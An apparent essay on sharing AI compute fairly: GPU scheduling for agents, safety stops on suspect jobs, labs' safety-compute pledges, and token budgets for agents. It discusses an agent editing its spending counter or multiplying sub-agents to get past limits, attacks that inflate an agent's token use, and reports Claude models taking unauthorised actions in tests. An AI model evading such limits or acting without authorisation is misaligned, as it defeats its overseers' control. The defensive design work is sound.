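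*SAGA* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) also schedules the whole task as one unit and defines fairness by the task's expected completion time. On 64 GPUs, the system finished coding and web-browsing tasks 1.64 times faster than a standard server, partly because it kept each agent's working memory on the GPU between calls, but it gave up about 30% of peak throughput. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of task length may be wrong for unfamiliar kinds of agent.

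Lee and colleagues avoid prediction altogether. Their system, Duru, compares the service an agent was entitled to so far with the work it has completed:

U = service due under equal sharing / work completed

Both quantities are in seconds of running alone. Suppose eight agents share four GPUs, each entitled to half a GPU. An agent that has spent 100 seconds waiting or running was due 50 seconds of service. If it has completed only 25 seconds of work, its U is 2. Time the agent spends using tools doesn't count, since it doesn't need the GPU then. Duru serves the agents with the highest U first, and it admits a waiting agent whose U has reached 1 even when memory is full.

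The tests mainly measured U at the 99th percentile, which shows how the worst-treated agents fared. Duru reduced it by 44% on average across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, with throughput between 92% and 127% of the baseline. Duru did worse than the baseline in one combination, where agents sent so much new input that much of the delay came from slow processing, which reordering the queue can't fix.

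Averages can hide this kind of unfairness. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, keeping agents' working memory on the GPU between calls cut the median U from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7. Most agents ran faster, but a few had to wait for GPU memory that idle agents were holding.

### Mixed chips force a choice

On identical chips, a scheduler can pass all four tests, at least in simple cases. When a cluster mixes generations of chip, some jobs gain much more than others from the newer ones. *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Mo, Xu and Lau, 2024) proves a limit for these mixed clusters. If a scheduler achieves the highest total output its fairness rule allows, it can't combine strategy-proofness with either envy-freeness or a sharing incentive.

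Suppose a cluster has one slow GPU and one fast one. User A's work runs twice as fast on the fast GPU and user B's runs five times as fast. The most productive envy-free division gives A the slow GPU and a quarter of the fast one, and B the other three-quarters. If each user's speed on the slow GPU counts as 1, A's output is 1.5 and B's is 3.75, for a total of 5.25.

Now suppose A falsely claims that its work runs four times as fast on the fast GPU. A then appears to envy B, so the scheduler has to raise A's share of that GPU from 25% to 37.5%. A's real output rises to 1.75, while the total falls to about 4.9. The proof shows that the user who gains least from fast chips can always get more by exaggerating, because the scheduler gives that user just enough to prevent envy. If B lies too, the result may be an equal split of both GPUs, with a total of 4.5.

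Mo and colleagues offer operators two modes. The first is for honest users and provides envy-freeness and a sharing incentive. The second is for users who may cheat, and it removes the reward for lying by giving all users the same output relative to their own speed on the slowest chip. In the example, the second mode gives A and B about 2.14 each. B would have produced 3 with half of each GPU, so B has good reason to leave, and the total of 4.29 is lower than if the operator had split each GPU in half.

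Within one company, it may be better to measure how fast each job runs than to design a scheduler on the assumption that users might lie. Mo and colleagues' system already profiles a sample of each user's work, though the user chooses the sample. A cloud provider with thousands of anonymous customers has less choice about guarding against lies. For safety work, I would not rely on any of these tests, because none of them covers what a job does with its chips.

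### Who counts as a claimant

Suppose three claimants have equal rights to 100 identical chips, so each gets a third. One of them is an agent, which then splits its task among eight sub-agents that each request chips separately. The scheduler now counts ten claimants and gives each of them ten chips, so the sub-agents hold 80 in total and the other two claimants hold 10 each. No claimant has misreported its needs, and the division is max-min fair among the ten.

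If the scheduler divides by principal instead, the agent's total share returns to a third, or just over four chips for each sub-agent. Splitting the task may still be worthwhile because the parts can run at the same time, but it no longer takes chips from anyone else.

Duru does something close to this. It gives an equal share to each root agent (the agent that started a task) and divides that share among the sub-agents that are waiting or running. But a root agent isn't a principal, so a user who starts eight root agents gets eight shares, and the other two claimants are back to ten chips each. Mo and colleagues address a similar problem for training jobs. Their scheduler treats each type of job as a separate "virtual user" and divides the real user's weight among them, so adding a new type doesn't increase the user's total weight.

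Sharing by principal works only if the operator can tell who the principal is. One person can open eight accounts, and an agent with a payment card might be able to do the same. Inside a company, the operator can mostly solve this by recording, for every job in a chain, which team started the first one. A public cloud provider would need to check identities, or at least link accounts that share a payment method.

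Some honest cases also have no obvious answer. A firm that runs agents for eight hospitals pays one bill, so by the definition used here it is one principal, and each hospital gets an eighth of a share. A ninth hospital that buys directly from the provider gets a whole share. The firm could pay for a higher weight, which seems reasonable for a commercial service. In a laboratory that divides chips equally between teams, someone has to decide whether a team of forty counts the same as a team of two. The formulas work with either answer, so setting the weights is a management decision.

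Safety limits should also apply per principal. If an operator limits an agent to 64 chips but the limit applies to each process separately, eight sub-agents can together use 512. The limit has to cover the combined use of the agent and everything that descends from it.

### Does stopping a suspect job wrong its owner?

The criteria so far concern how long people wait for one another. A job may also wait because an operator stopped it on suspicion, and its owner may have done nothing wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are dangerous, and a detector flags nine of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. It flags about 59 jobs, of which about 50 are harmless.

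I think the owner has a complaint only if the operator broke a promise or acted carelessly. Someone who submits a best-effort job to DeepShare has agreed that the job may lose its chips. Wang and colleagues exempt guaranteed jobs from preemption, but a safety rule can't exempt them, because a dangerous job may well have a guarantee. The operator should say in advance that a guarantee protects a job from other users' demand but not from a safety stop.

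Giving notice of a particular stop is more awkward than giving notice of the rule, because a warning that also reaches the agent gives the agent time to act on it. The operator can pause the job first, then immediately tell the owner why and whom to contact.

An appeal needs a reviewer who didn't order the stop. It also needs a deadline, because an indefinite hold amounts to termination. Winning the appeal helps much less if the operator terminated the job instead of pausing it.

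Compensation is simplest when the loss is chip-hours. Suppose the operator halts the 512-chip RL run half an hour after its last checkpoint, holds it for three hours, and then clears it. The run has to repeat 256 chip-hours of work, which the operator can credit to the owner's quota. The credit doesn't make up for the three-hour delay, which could matter more if the owner had a deadline. The credit should come from a central budget. If the safety team had to cover the credit for every false alarm, it would soon raise fewer alarms, including fewer real ones.

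Only some schedulers would automatically compensate the owner for the stop. DeepShare smooths its score over less than a second, so the owner would look fully served soon after the job got its chips back. Themis would count all three hours because they delay the job's finish, and the resulting higher ρ would help the job in later auctions.

Keeping this long history is dangerous while an agent is under suspicion. If an operator slowed the agent for safety reasons and Duru treated the delay as unfairness, the agent's U would rise, and Duru would undo the throttle by moving the agent up the queue or admitting it over the memory limit. The scheduler needs to exclude held and throttled jobs from this correction, and add the lost time to their score only after a reviewer has cleared them.

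The way DeepShare chooses which jobs to preempt would need a similar change. It treats previous interruptions as a reason to spare a best-effort job. This distributes interruptions fairly when the scheduler only needs to free up chips, but previous interruptions would be a poor reason to spare a job that keeps triggering alarms.

### Fairness between organisations

No global scheduler allocates the world's computing power. Chips go to organisations that can pay for them, often years ahead, and most universities and many governments cannot afford large amounts of compute at the prices and prepayments required in 2026. Proposals for fairer access try to change who gets capacity in the first place.

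Several governments already pay for computing power for researchers and startups. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which offers researchers time on public machines and on capacity that companies contribute. In the same year, India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission, partly to subsidise GPU time for startups and academics. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. A government could go further and require large cloud providers to reserve a percentage of their chips for public-interest work, much as the hypothetical cluster reserves a minimum share for safety work.

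The case for giving academics computing power is that they can check companies' claims and study questions with no commercial return. For poorer countries, the case rests partly on who benefits from AI and partly on the risk of depending on foreign suppliers who can raise prices or cut off access. Public-interest projects, such as models for languages with few paying customers, may be worth far more to the people they serve than those people could bid.

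Choosing the claimants is even harder when countries share chips than it is inside a cluster. Suppose an international fund has 1,320 chips for two countries. One has 10 million people and 5,000 AI researchers, and the other has 100 million people and 1,000 researchers. Equal shares by country give each 660. Dividing by population gives the smaller country 120 and the larger 1,200, while dividing by number of researchers gives them 1,100 and 220. Each rule is defensible, and max-min fairness doesn't determine which one to use.

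One obvious objection is that a university without engineers or reliable electricity may leave donated chips idle, and would benefit more from money or training. Dividing 5,000 chips among 500 groups also gives each group only ten, which is enough to study small models but far too few to train a large one. Applicants will describe whatever they do as in the public interest, and the officials who choose among them may favour friends or national champions. At least in the short run, reserving chips for some users raises prices for the rest, including small companies that don't qualify.

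Wider access could also give more people dangerous capabilities. This is a serious objection to giving away large clusters unconditionally, but a much weaker one to giving a few dozen chips to a group that tests existing models. Time on a machine that someone else operates is easier to supervise and withdraw than hardware the recipient owns, but that ease of withdrawal is a drawback for a country worried about dependence. Published rules on when the host may suspend access, with an appeal to someone outside the host's government, would partly address that worry.

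For research and public-interest work, hosted access with those protections seems the better place to start. It wastes less when a project fails, because the operator can give the remaining computing time to the next applicant, and it doesn't require every recipient to build a data centre. But a country that wants to keep its hospitals' AI systems running during a dispute with the host needs some capacity of its own, even if the chips are idle more often.

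## How much compute goes to safety work

In the invented cluster, the operator reserves a fixed number of chips for safety work, and anyone who can read the scheduler's records can check that the chips are there. AI companies tend to announce percentages or use vaguer terms instead. In the best-documented case, outsiders learned only from leaks whether the company had kept its promise.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

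In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. According to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it had never received anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*).

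The words "secured to date" limit the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so chips it bought later don't count. The schedule is less clear, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1 to 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

These readings give very different amounts of compute. Suppose the compute secured by July 2023 came to 100 million chip-hours a year, and OpenAI's capacity then doubled annually, for a total of 1,500 million over four years. If the team got 20% of the original amount each year, it would receive 80 million chip-hours, or about 5% of the total. If it got 5% of the original amount each year, it would receive 20 million, or just over 1%. Quartz described the pledge as 20% of the company's computing power over four years, which would be 300 million chip-hours, fifteen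 times the smallest figure.

If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, nobody could have shown by May 2024 that OpenAI had broken the promise. But once OpenAI disbanded the team, it was unclear who would have used that compute.

The team's compute came from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could request extra "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests, even though its total compute was far below the promised share. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

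So the pledge never guaranteed the team a minimum amount of compute, and the team had to argue for chips alongside everyone else. The sources said that only Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who led the team, had enough influence to win those arguments. He stopped directing it after November 2023, when he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five sources said the shortage then grew worse, while another said it had existed from the start.

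These people spoke anonymously, so the details of who refused what are hard to check. The shortage is better supported, because Jan Leike, the team's other leader, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn doesn't say how much compute the team received.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company's expanded monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though the figure varies widely between workloads. The monitoring covers RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the more capable model OpenAI was then developing, it covers all inference with tools.

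That estimate is a better basis for the earlier example, which assumed that one monitoring chip was enough for every ten agent chips. At OpenAI's rate, one monitoring chip would be enough for five agent chips, so with 30 chips monitoring it, the research agent could use 150 chips instead of 300.

The 20% doesn't show how much of OpenAI's total compute goes to monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its compute it monitors. If it monitored a tenth of its total compute, all of it for inference, monitoring would use 2% of the total. A few weeks later, The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* referred to "a 20% compute overhead on safety monitoring" without specifying that the 20% is relative to the monitored inference compute. Readers could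 easily take this to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, as they could with Quartz's version of the 2023 pledge.

OpenAI also gave safety and alignment jobs priority when it moved Astra jobs to more secure systems. It had paused many of those jobs until it could move them. This priority may help safety researchers more than a larger share of chips would, since extra chips don't help them study the newest model if they aren't allowed to run it.

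According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported by The Next Web, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra on 7 August. The allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had held about a quarter of the GPUs in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

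The Next Web concludes that restricting one use of compute mostly shifts that compute to other uses. That seems right, but the figures break down GPUs by model, not purpose, so they can't show whether safety work received more compute. They do show that a large company can reallocate a substantial part of its research compute within a week.

Anthropic's announcements have mostly concerned people and time. Amodei (2026), who runs the company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that, by the start of September, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests. It had also assigned researchers who normally train new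 models to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. None of this can be converted into a share of compute, though it may have achieved more than extra chips would have, because many security faults need an engineer's attention.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to extend the delay if its security work was not far enough along. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

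The other commitment concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. As worded, this lets the company use the new model for safety research during that time. The commitment restricts only how the new model is used, so it doesn't reserve any chips for safety, and capability researchers can keep using older models.

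Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation that would include speed limits of this kind for the whole industry. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if a model that nobody can stop is six generations away, waiting 14 days per generation would delay it by only 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

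Häggström bases his figure on the assumption, which he calls optimistic, that no progress happens during the wait. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. At that rate, even 14 days with no AI help would delay progress by only about seven days, or 42 days over six generations. The real delay would be shorter still because older models remain available. If new models come to speed up research much more than they do now, each wait would delay it by closer to the full 14 days, so the rule would have more effect as the danger grew.

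### One company, six percentages

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, and that a "big chunk" of the compute apparently went to safety and alignment. That phrase gives little indication of the actual amount.

The company has 100,000 identical chips, all busy for a month. Customers use 45,000. Pretraining, the first stage of building a model, uses 17,000. RL runs use 25,000, of which 15,000 generate attempts at tasks. Monitoring those attempts at OpenAI's rate takes another 3,000. The last 10,000 chips run experiments: 5,000 for capability research, 2,000 for safety research and 3,000 to improve reward models, which score a model's attempts during RL.

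| What the company counts as safety | What it divides by | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Safety research (2,000) | All chips (100,000) | 2% |
| Safety research and monitoring (5,000) | All chips (100,000) | 5% |
| Safety research, monitoring and reward models (8,000) | All chips (100,000) | 8% |
| Safety research, monitoring and reward models (8,000) | Chips not serving customers (55,000) | 15% |
| Monitoring (3,000) | The inference it monitors (15,000) | 20% |
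| Safety research and reward models (5,000) | Chips running experiments (10,000) | 50% |

The company could truthfully publish any of these figures. A rival that announced 10% might be doing much more or much less for safety than this company.

The denominator can also change while safety work stays the same. If the company postpones pretraining and gives those 17,000 chips to customers, the fourth share rises from 15% to 21%, even though safety teams have no more chips than before. If engineers find a way to monitor equally well with half the compute, the fifth share falls from 20% to 10% with no loss of safety. A company that reports using a large share of compute for monitoring might be especially careful, or it might have an inefficient monitor or unusually dangerous jobs.

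Safety work is hard to define. OpenAI lists better reward models among its alignment measures because they can detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. They can also stop a model from earning high scores without doing the task, which makes the model more useful to customers. Monitoring is clearly safety work, but it controls current models, whereas the Superalignment team studied systems that did not exist yet. A company that promised 20% of its compute for safety could use it all on monitoring and do no research on future systems.

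A percentage means little unless the company states what it counts as safety work and what total it divides by, and someone outside the company checks both. The scheduler already records how many chips each job used and for how long. An auditor could draw a random sample of chip-hours from those records and examine what the jobs did. Sampling by job instead would select mostly small jobs, even though a few large ones use most of the compute.

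Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Such an assessor could also check compute shares if the company allowed enough access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that companies will. He writes that evaluators working inside the laboratories have not received the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a company could meet a legal requirement for risk reports without taking them seriously. A compute report would be somewhat harder to fake than a risk report because it is based on machine records, but the company would still label the jobs.

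### Moving compute away from the riskiest research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems work to improve AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) assessed that request in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, but want the government to prepare for it.

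The summary *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that the government define thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. Those resources could go to making further automation safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

Moving chips from capability experiments to other work costs a company less than leaving them idle. The invented company could move 5,000 chips to monitoring, raising the number used there from 3,000 to 8,000, or use them to serve more customers. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that the move could be quick. But the company would choose how to use the chips, and if most went to serving customers, the extra revenue could pay for more research chips the following year.

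A rule can reserve a share of compute for safety without limiting the risky work. Suppose the invented company doubles its fleet to 200,000 chips and raises safety research from 2% of the total to 10%. Safety researchers now have 20,000 chips, ten times as many as before, but capability experiments can still double from 5,000 chips to 10,000, which speeds up the risky research. A ceiling of 5,000 chips on those experiments would have held their compute constant, though better algorithms could still get more out of each chip. A government that wants to slow the research therefore needs the ceiling, but the reserved share may be enough if it mainly wants more safety research.

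A company that restrains its own research may lose ground to rivals that don't. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this was Anthropic's main justification for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. The earlier policy had committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so restraint by one company might not make the world much safer. Anthropic now accepts 14 days on its own, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for everyone, which fits that argument. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

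Amodei also believes that good practices spread because recruits and customers prefer the companies that adopt them. In 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, which is some evidence for this. But admitting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a tenth of a research cluster, so it would be rash to expect rivals to copy a large reallocation voluntarily. Fist and colleagues want any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries, which favours a threshold that applies to every leading developer.

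Companies could also relabel their work. Under a rule that limits capability research, a team has an incentive to describe its next experiment as an evaluation, and even an honest team may not know which description is right. Anthropic's 14-day rule has this weakness because it depends on what the research is "aimed at". A rule based on which model a job runs and which systems it can reach would be easier to check from the records. For instance, a company could bar a new model from its research cluster for the first 60 days, except for safety jobs that an outside reviewer had approved, though this would also block some harmless work.

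Even accurately labelled safety research can speed up capabilities. Better reward models do so directly. Monitoring does so indirectly, because a company that can watch its RL runs closely may be willing to run more of them. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold in August while it checked its safeguards and gathered evidence of alignment, so success in that work would help the run go ahead. This is a poor reason to withhold compute from monitoring, since an unmonitored run would be worse, but it means that a rising safety share is not evidence that a laboratory has slowed down.

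## Spending limits for AI agents

Operators have to apply any limit on a kind of research to individual jobs. An agent works by making a series of model calls, so the operator's software can count the tokens or money the agent spends and check the total against the limit before each call.

### Rate and total

The usual way to limit a rate is the token bucket, which engineers have used in computer networks for decades. The "tokens" in the name are permits, but here one permit will pay for one token of text. The bucket holds at most b permits and gains r permits a minute until it is full. Each call removes as many permits as it needs, and waits if there are too few. Over any period of t minutes, the agent can use the permits that were in the bucket at the start, which is at most b, plus the rt that arrived since:

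consumption in time t ≤ rt + b

With r = 1,000 and b = 20,000, an agent can use up to 30,000 tokens in ten minutes and 1.46 million in a day. A larger b allows bigger bursts, while r determines the long-run average.

A token bucket doesn't limit total spending, because the amount it allows keeps growing with time. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two of four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000, an average of about $178 an hour. If the agents spent at a steady rate, a limit of $200 an hour would never have slowed them, but a total cap of $1,000 would have stopped them in under six hours.

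A cap that renews every day, like Windsurf's, limits the rate of use, but only loosely over short periods. An agent with a daily cap of a million tokens could use two million within ten minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. A token bucket that holds a million and refills at a million a day would allow only about 1,007,000 in the same period. Both still let the total grow for as long as the agent runs, so an operator who also wants to set a maximum loss needs a lifetime cap.

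### Overruns in practice

Nobody knows how often agents overspend, but it happens repeatedly. For *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects, mostly software for building agents, for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Khan kept 110 of 167 candidate reports, including 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026. Most of the other 47 were requests for budget features or admissions by maintainers that such a feature was missing or broken.

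Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause, including those in which nobody overspent. Retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a step that fails, accounted for 27. The software hid or miscounted the cost in 22. Another 13 involved an agent's history growing too long, 12 involved a missing budget feature, and 11 involved delegation to sub-agents. The remaining 25 concerned stored data, images and settings that the software silently ignored. A second reader agreed only moderately with these labels, partly because many incidents had more than one cause.

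Most documented losses are modest. In the largest, one user unintentionally spent about $2,150. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, lost $235 in four days because the tool was stuck in a loop, repeatedly condensing its own history. In another case, the component that monitored an agent used up to 2 million tokens in a single call, so monitoring software needs a budget too. Maintainers fixed some of these bugs within a day or two, but users had already lost money.

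Khan's catalogue can't show how common overspending is, because Khan searched for it in projects already known to have budget features or budget problems. Khan also checked 20 popular projects chosen without budget-related keywords and found similar reports in 12, though only one person classified them. Neither search covered closed commercial products.

### Telling a model its budget

The easiest way to limit an agent is to state its budget in the prompt. Ye and Tan cite a study, TALE, in which this cut token use by 68% and accuracy by less than 5%. But the models often exceeded tight budgets, which is when a limit matters most. A model has no exact count of what it has used unless other software supplies one, and a prompt can't force it to stop when the budget runs out.

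Ye and Tan therefore combine the prompt with a separate program that counts tokens after each action and halts the agent if it is over its limit. They gave 50 research topics to a chain of three agents, each with its own budget. Despite the prompt, one agent used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the program halted it, because the program can only detect overspending after an action is finished.

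Another of their experiments shows how much a prompt can help when the agent follows it. A pair of agents wrote and checked code for 70 problems, first with no token limit and up to six rounds of revision, then with a 50,000-token budget and up to three rounds. In the second condition, the prompt also reported how many tokens the agents had used. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, so far below the cap that the cap can have stopped few runs, if any. The prompts and the limit on rounds probably account for most of the drop. The agents solved 37 problems with the budget and 42 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

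### Reserving before the call

To stop an agent before it overspends, the operator has to know the most that the next call could cost. The input is already written, so software can count it. The output is unknown, but most model providers let the caller set a maximum length. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, write the amount to reserve as:

q = I + O

Here, I is the input count plus a small margin for error, and O is the maximum output. If q is more than the agent has left, the software refuses the call. Otherwise it sets q aside, runs the call, records the actual use, and returns the rest.

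Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens left and is about to make a call with 12,000 tokens of input and at most 4,000 of output. The software reserves 16,000, which leaves 84,000 for other calls. If the call uses only 13,500, the software returns the unused 2,500 and the agent has 86,500 left. As long as no call uses more than its reservation, total use can't exceed the budget.

Khan compared this method with five alternatives on a task that made an agent retry repeatedly, with a spending cap of two US cents. Three of the alternatives limited the number of steps but ignored their price. The other two tracked spending but checked it only after each call. All five overspent in all 30 runs, while the reservation method never did. Those runs were almost identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so they provide less evidence than 30 varied runs would. In a further 160 runs with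 varying randomness, which are better evidence, the reservation method neither overspent nor refused a call it should have allowed.

Khan's tool is written in Rust, a programming language with strict rules about how programs use data, but a four-line Python counter did equally well in the single-agent tests with the same cost estimates. Khan also tested Ye and Tan's system with a cap that left room for one call, and all three tools allowed the first call and refused the second. The important thing is that developers include a check before every call.

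A reservation usually ties up more money than the call costs, because a safe estimate is usually too high. Khan's default estimator, which works from the length of the text, reserved a median of 2.5 times the actual cost and a mean of 6.2 times. An agent near its cap may therefore have to stop with money left. Exact token counts bring the reservation down to about 1.0 to 1.1 times the cost, but add one to two seconds per call. That delay hardly matters for overnight work but would annoy a customer waiting for an answer.

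### Ten workers and one balance

Suppose 100,000 tokens remain and ten workers run in parallel, each about to spend 80,000. Each worker checks the balance, sees 100,000 and starts. Together they spend 800,000, eight times the balance. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on whether one worker's spending is recorded before another worker checks the balance.

In a reservation system, the software checks the balance and deducts the 80,000 in a single step that no other worker can interrupt. The first worker's reservation leaves a balance of 20,000, so the software refuses the other nine. If the first worker uses only 30,000, settlement returns 50,000 and raises the balance to 70,000, which is still too little for a second reservation.

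Khan ran a smaller version with three workers and a spending cap of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a US cent. Every call cost 23 units. Without reservations, all three workers ran in each of the 30 trials and spent 69 units, which exceeded the cap. With reservations, the software never overspent, but it let only one worker run per trial. It reserved an estimated 31 units per call, so two reservations would have exceeded the cap at 62 units, even though two calls would have cost only 46.

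Khan's tool represents the budget as a value that a program can't copy or spend twice, so the Rust compiler rejects any program in which workers share a balance without coordination. A careful programmer can avoid the race in any language, and a Python version with a lock on the balance also never overspent. Rust's advantage is that the compiler catches the mistake before the agents run.

The connection can also drop after the software sends a request, leaving it unclear whether the provider ran the model and charged for it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents that saves each reservation to permanent storage before sending the request. If the system can confirm that the call never started, it releases the reservation. If the outcome is unclear, it charges the maximum unless a better measurement exists, and it doesn't automatically repeat the call, since the first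 attempt may have worked.

Charging the maximum for each dropped call keeps the agent within its cap, but a bad network can then use up its budget. In the earlier example, six dropped calls at 16,000 tokens each would use 96,000 of the 100,000 tokens without producing anything. Refunding every dropped call would be worse for safety, because the provider may still bill for some of them and the agent could then exceed its cap. An operator could reduce the waste by comparing the records with the provider's bill and refunding whatever the provider didn't charge.

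### Budgets for sub-agents

An agent's token budget, like a limit on chips, has to cover its sub-agents. The tokens a parent agent uses, plus the tokens it allocates to them, must stay within its budget.

Suppose a parent agent has 1,000,000 tokens, keeps 100,000 and gives 300,000 to each of three children. One child then passes 100,000 to each of two sub-agents and keeps 100,000. There are now six agents, and their budgets still add up to 1,000,000. Adding more levels doesn't change the total, because each agent can only divide what it already has.

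Ye and Tan suggest that the parent divide its budget equally, by the expected difficulty of each task, or by request with an upper limit. They also hold back 10 to 15% for surprises and return a finished child's unused budget to a common pool. In their 50 research trials, the parent never allocated more than its own budget. This measured allocation, though, and the agent that used 56,000 tokens still exceeded its share by 16,000. A 15% reserve from the chain's budget of 100,000 would have been 15,000 tokens, slightly too few to cover the excess.

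Dividing a budget in advance can also leave every worker with too little. When Khan split the 60 units among three workers, each got 20, less than the 31 needed to reserve a call, so none could start. With 100 units, each worker got 33, and all three finished, using 69 units in total.

Zhang's system charges each use to the agent responsible and to every agent above it, so a parent with 1,000,000 tokens could safely set a limit of 500,000 for each of three children. If two reached their limits, the parent's account would be empty and the third would have to stop. Sharing the budget this way wastes less than fixed shares when nobody knows which child will need the most, but heavy use by one child can leave too little for the others. Fixed shares seem better when one child does safety checks, since its siblings can't use up its budget.

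### When somebody wants the agent to overspend

An attacker who controls a web page or database that an agent reads can also cause overspending deliberately, for example by adding a huge block of text. The text stays in the agent's history, so it adds to the cost of every later call.

Chen and colleagues designed their system for this threat. Before the agent starts, trusted software divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks and gives each one a single token budget. The agent can't get a second budget by restarting a subtask, renaming it or changing its plan. Each budget is based on the high end of what normal runs of similar tasks have needed, plus 2%. The whole task also has a cap.

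If a subtask uses up its token budget, the trusted software freezes it and may let it try again with tokens from a recovery pool. This pool is 10% of the overall cap, allows at most three attempts per task and never refills. If every interruption came with a new budget, an attacker could get the agent more tokens by interrupting it.

Chen and colleagues tested two models on 127 tasks in customer service and similar areas. Without an attack, the limits did not lower overall success, which stayed at 76% with one model and rose from 83% to 86% with the other. Average token use changed by less than 2%. The table shows results for the first model, Qwen3.8-Flash, under the strongest version of each attack.

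| Attack | Average tokens, no limits | Average tokens, with limits | Change in success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text that stays in the agent's history | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One very large tool output | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Repeated false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The limits helped most against very large outputs and very little against false errors. With 127 tasks, changes of 3 or 5 points are about four or six tasks, so I wouldn't draw much from them. The 14-point fall is more serious, because it means an attacker who can't run up the bill may still be able to stop the work.

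Across all strengths of attack, the system completed 55 to 64% of tasks with the recovery pool and only 21 to 31% without it. An operator who ends an agent when its budget runs out can therefore expect to lose a lot of legitimate work under attack.

The comparison agent had limits on steps and time but no token cap, so the experiment shows only that the whole system does better than an agent without a token cap. It does not show whether budgets for each subtask work better than one cap on the whole task. The subtask budgets also depend on records of similar work, so the operator of an open-ended research agent would have to guess a budget and revise it.

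These limits assume that the agent can't alter or bypass the spending records. In Chen and colleagues' design, every call passes through a gateway that holds the passwords for the model and tools. The agent has no passwords of its own, so it stops if the gateway fails. This makes the design fail-closed, but it also means that one failure stops every agent behind the gateway. A counter inside the agent's program is easier to install, but an agent that can edit its code might be able to change the counter. This matters more if getting past the limit would help the agent reach its goal.

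### What the meter misses

The records are only as accurate as the provider's reports. Some models reason at length before they answer, and the provider charges for that hidden text. Khan puts it at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer, and the usual output limit doesn't always cover it. In that case, the operator has to set a separate limit on reasoning, if the provider offers one, and include it in the reservation.

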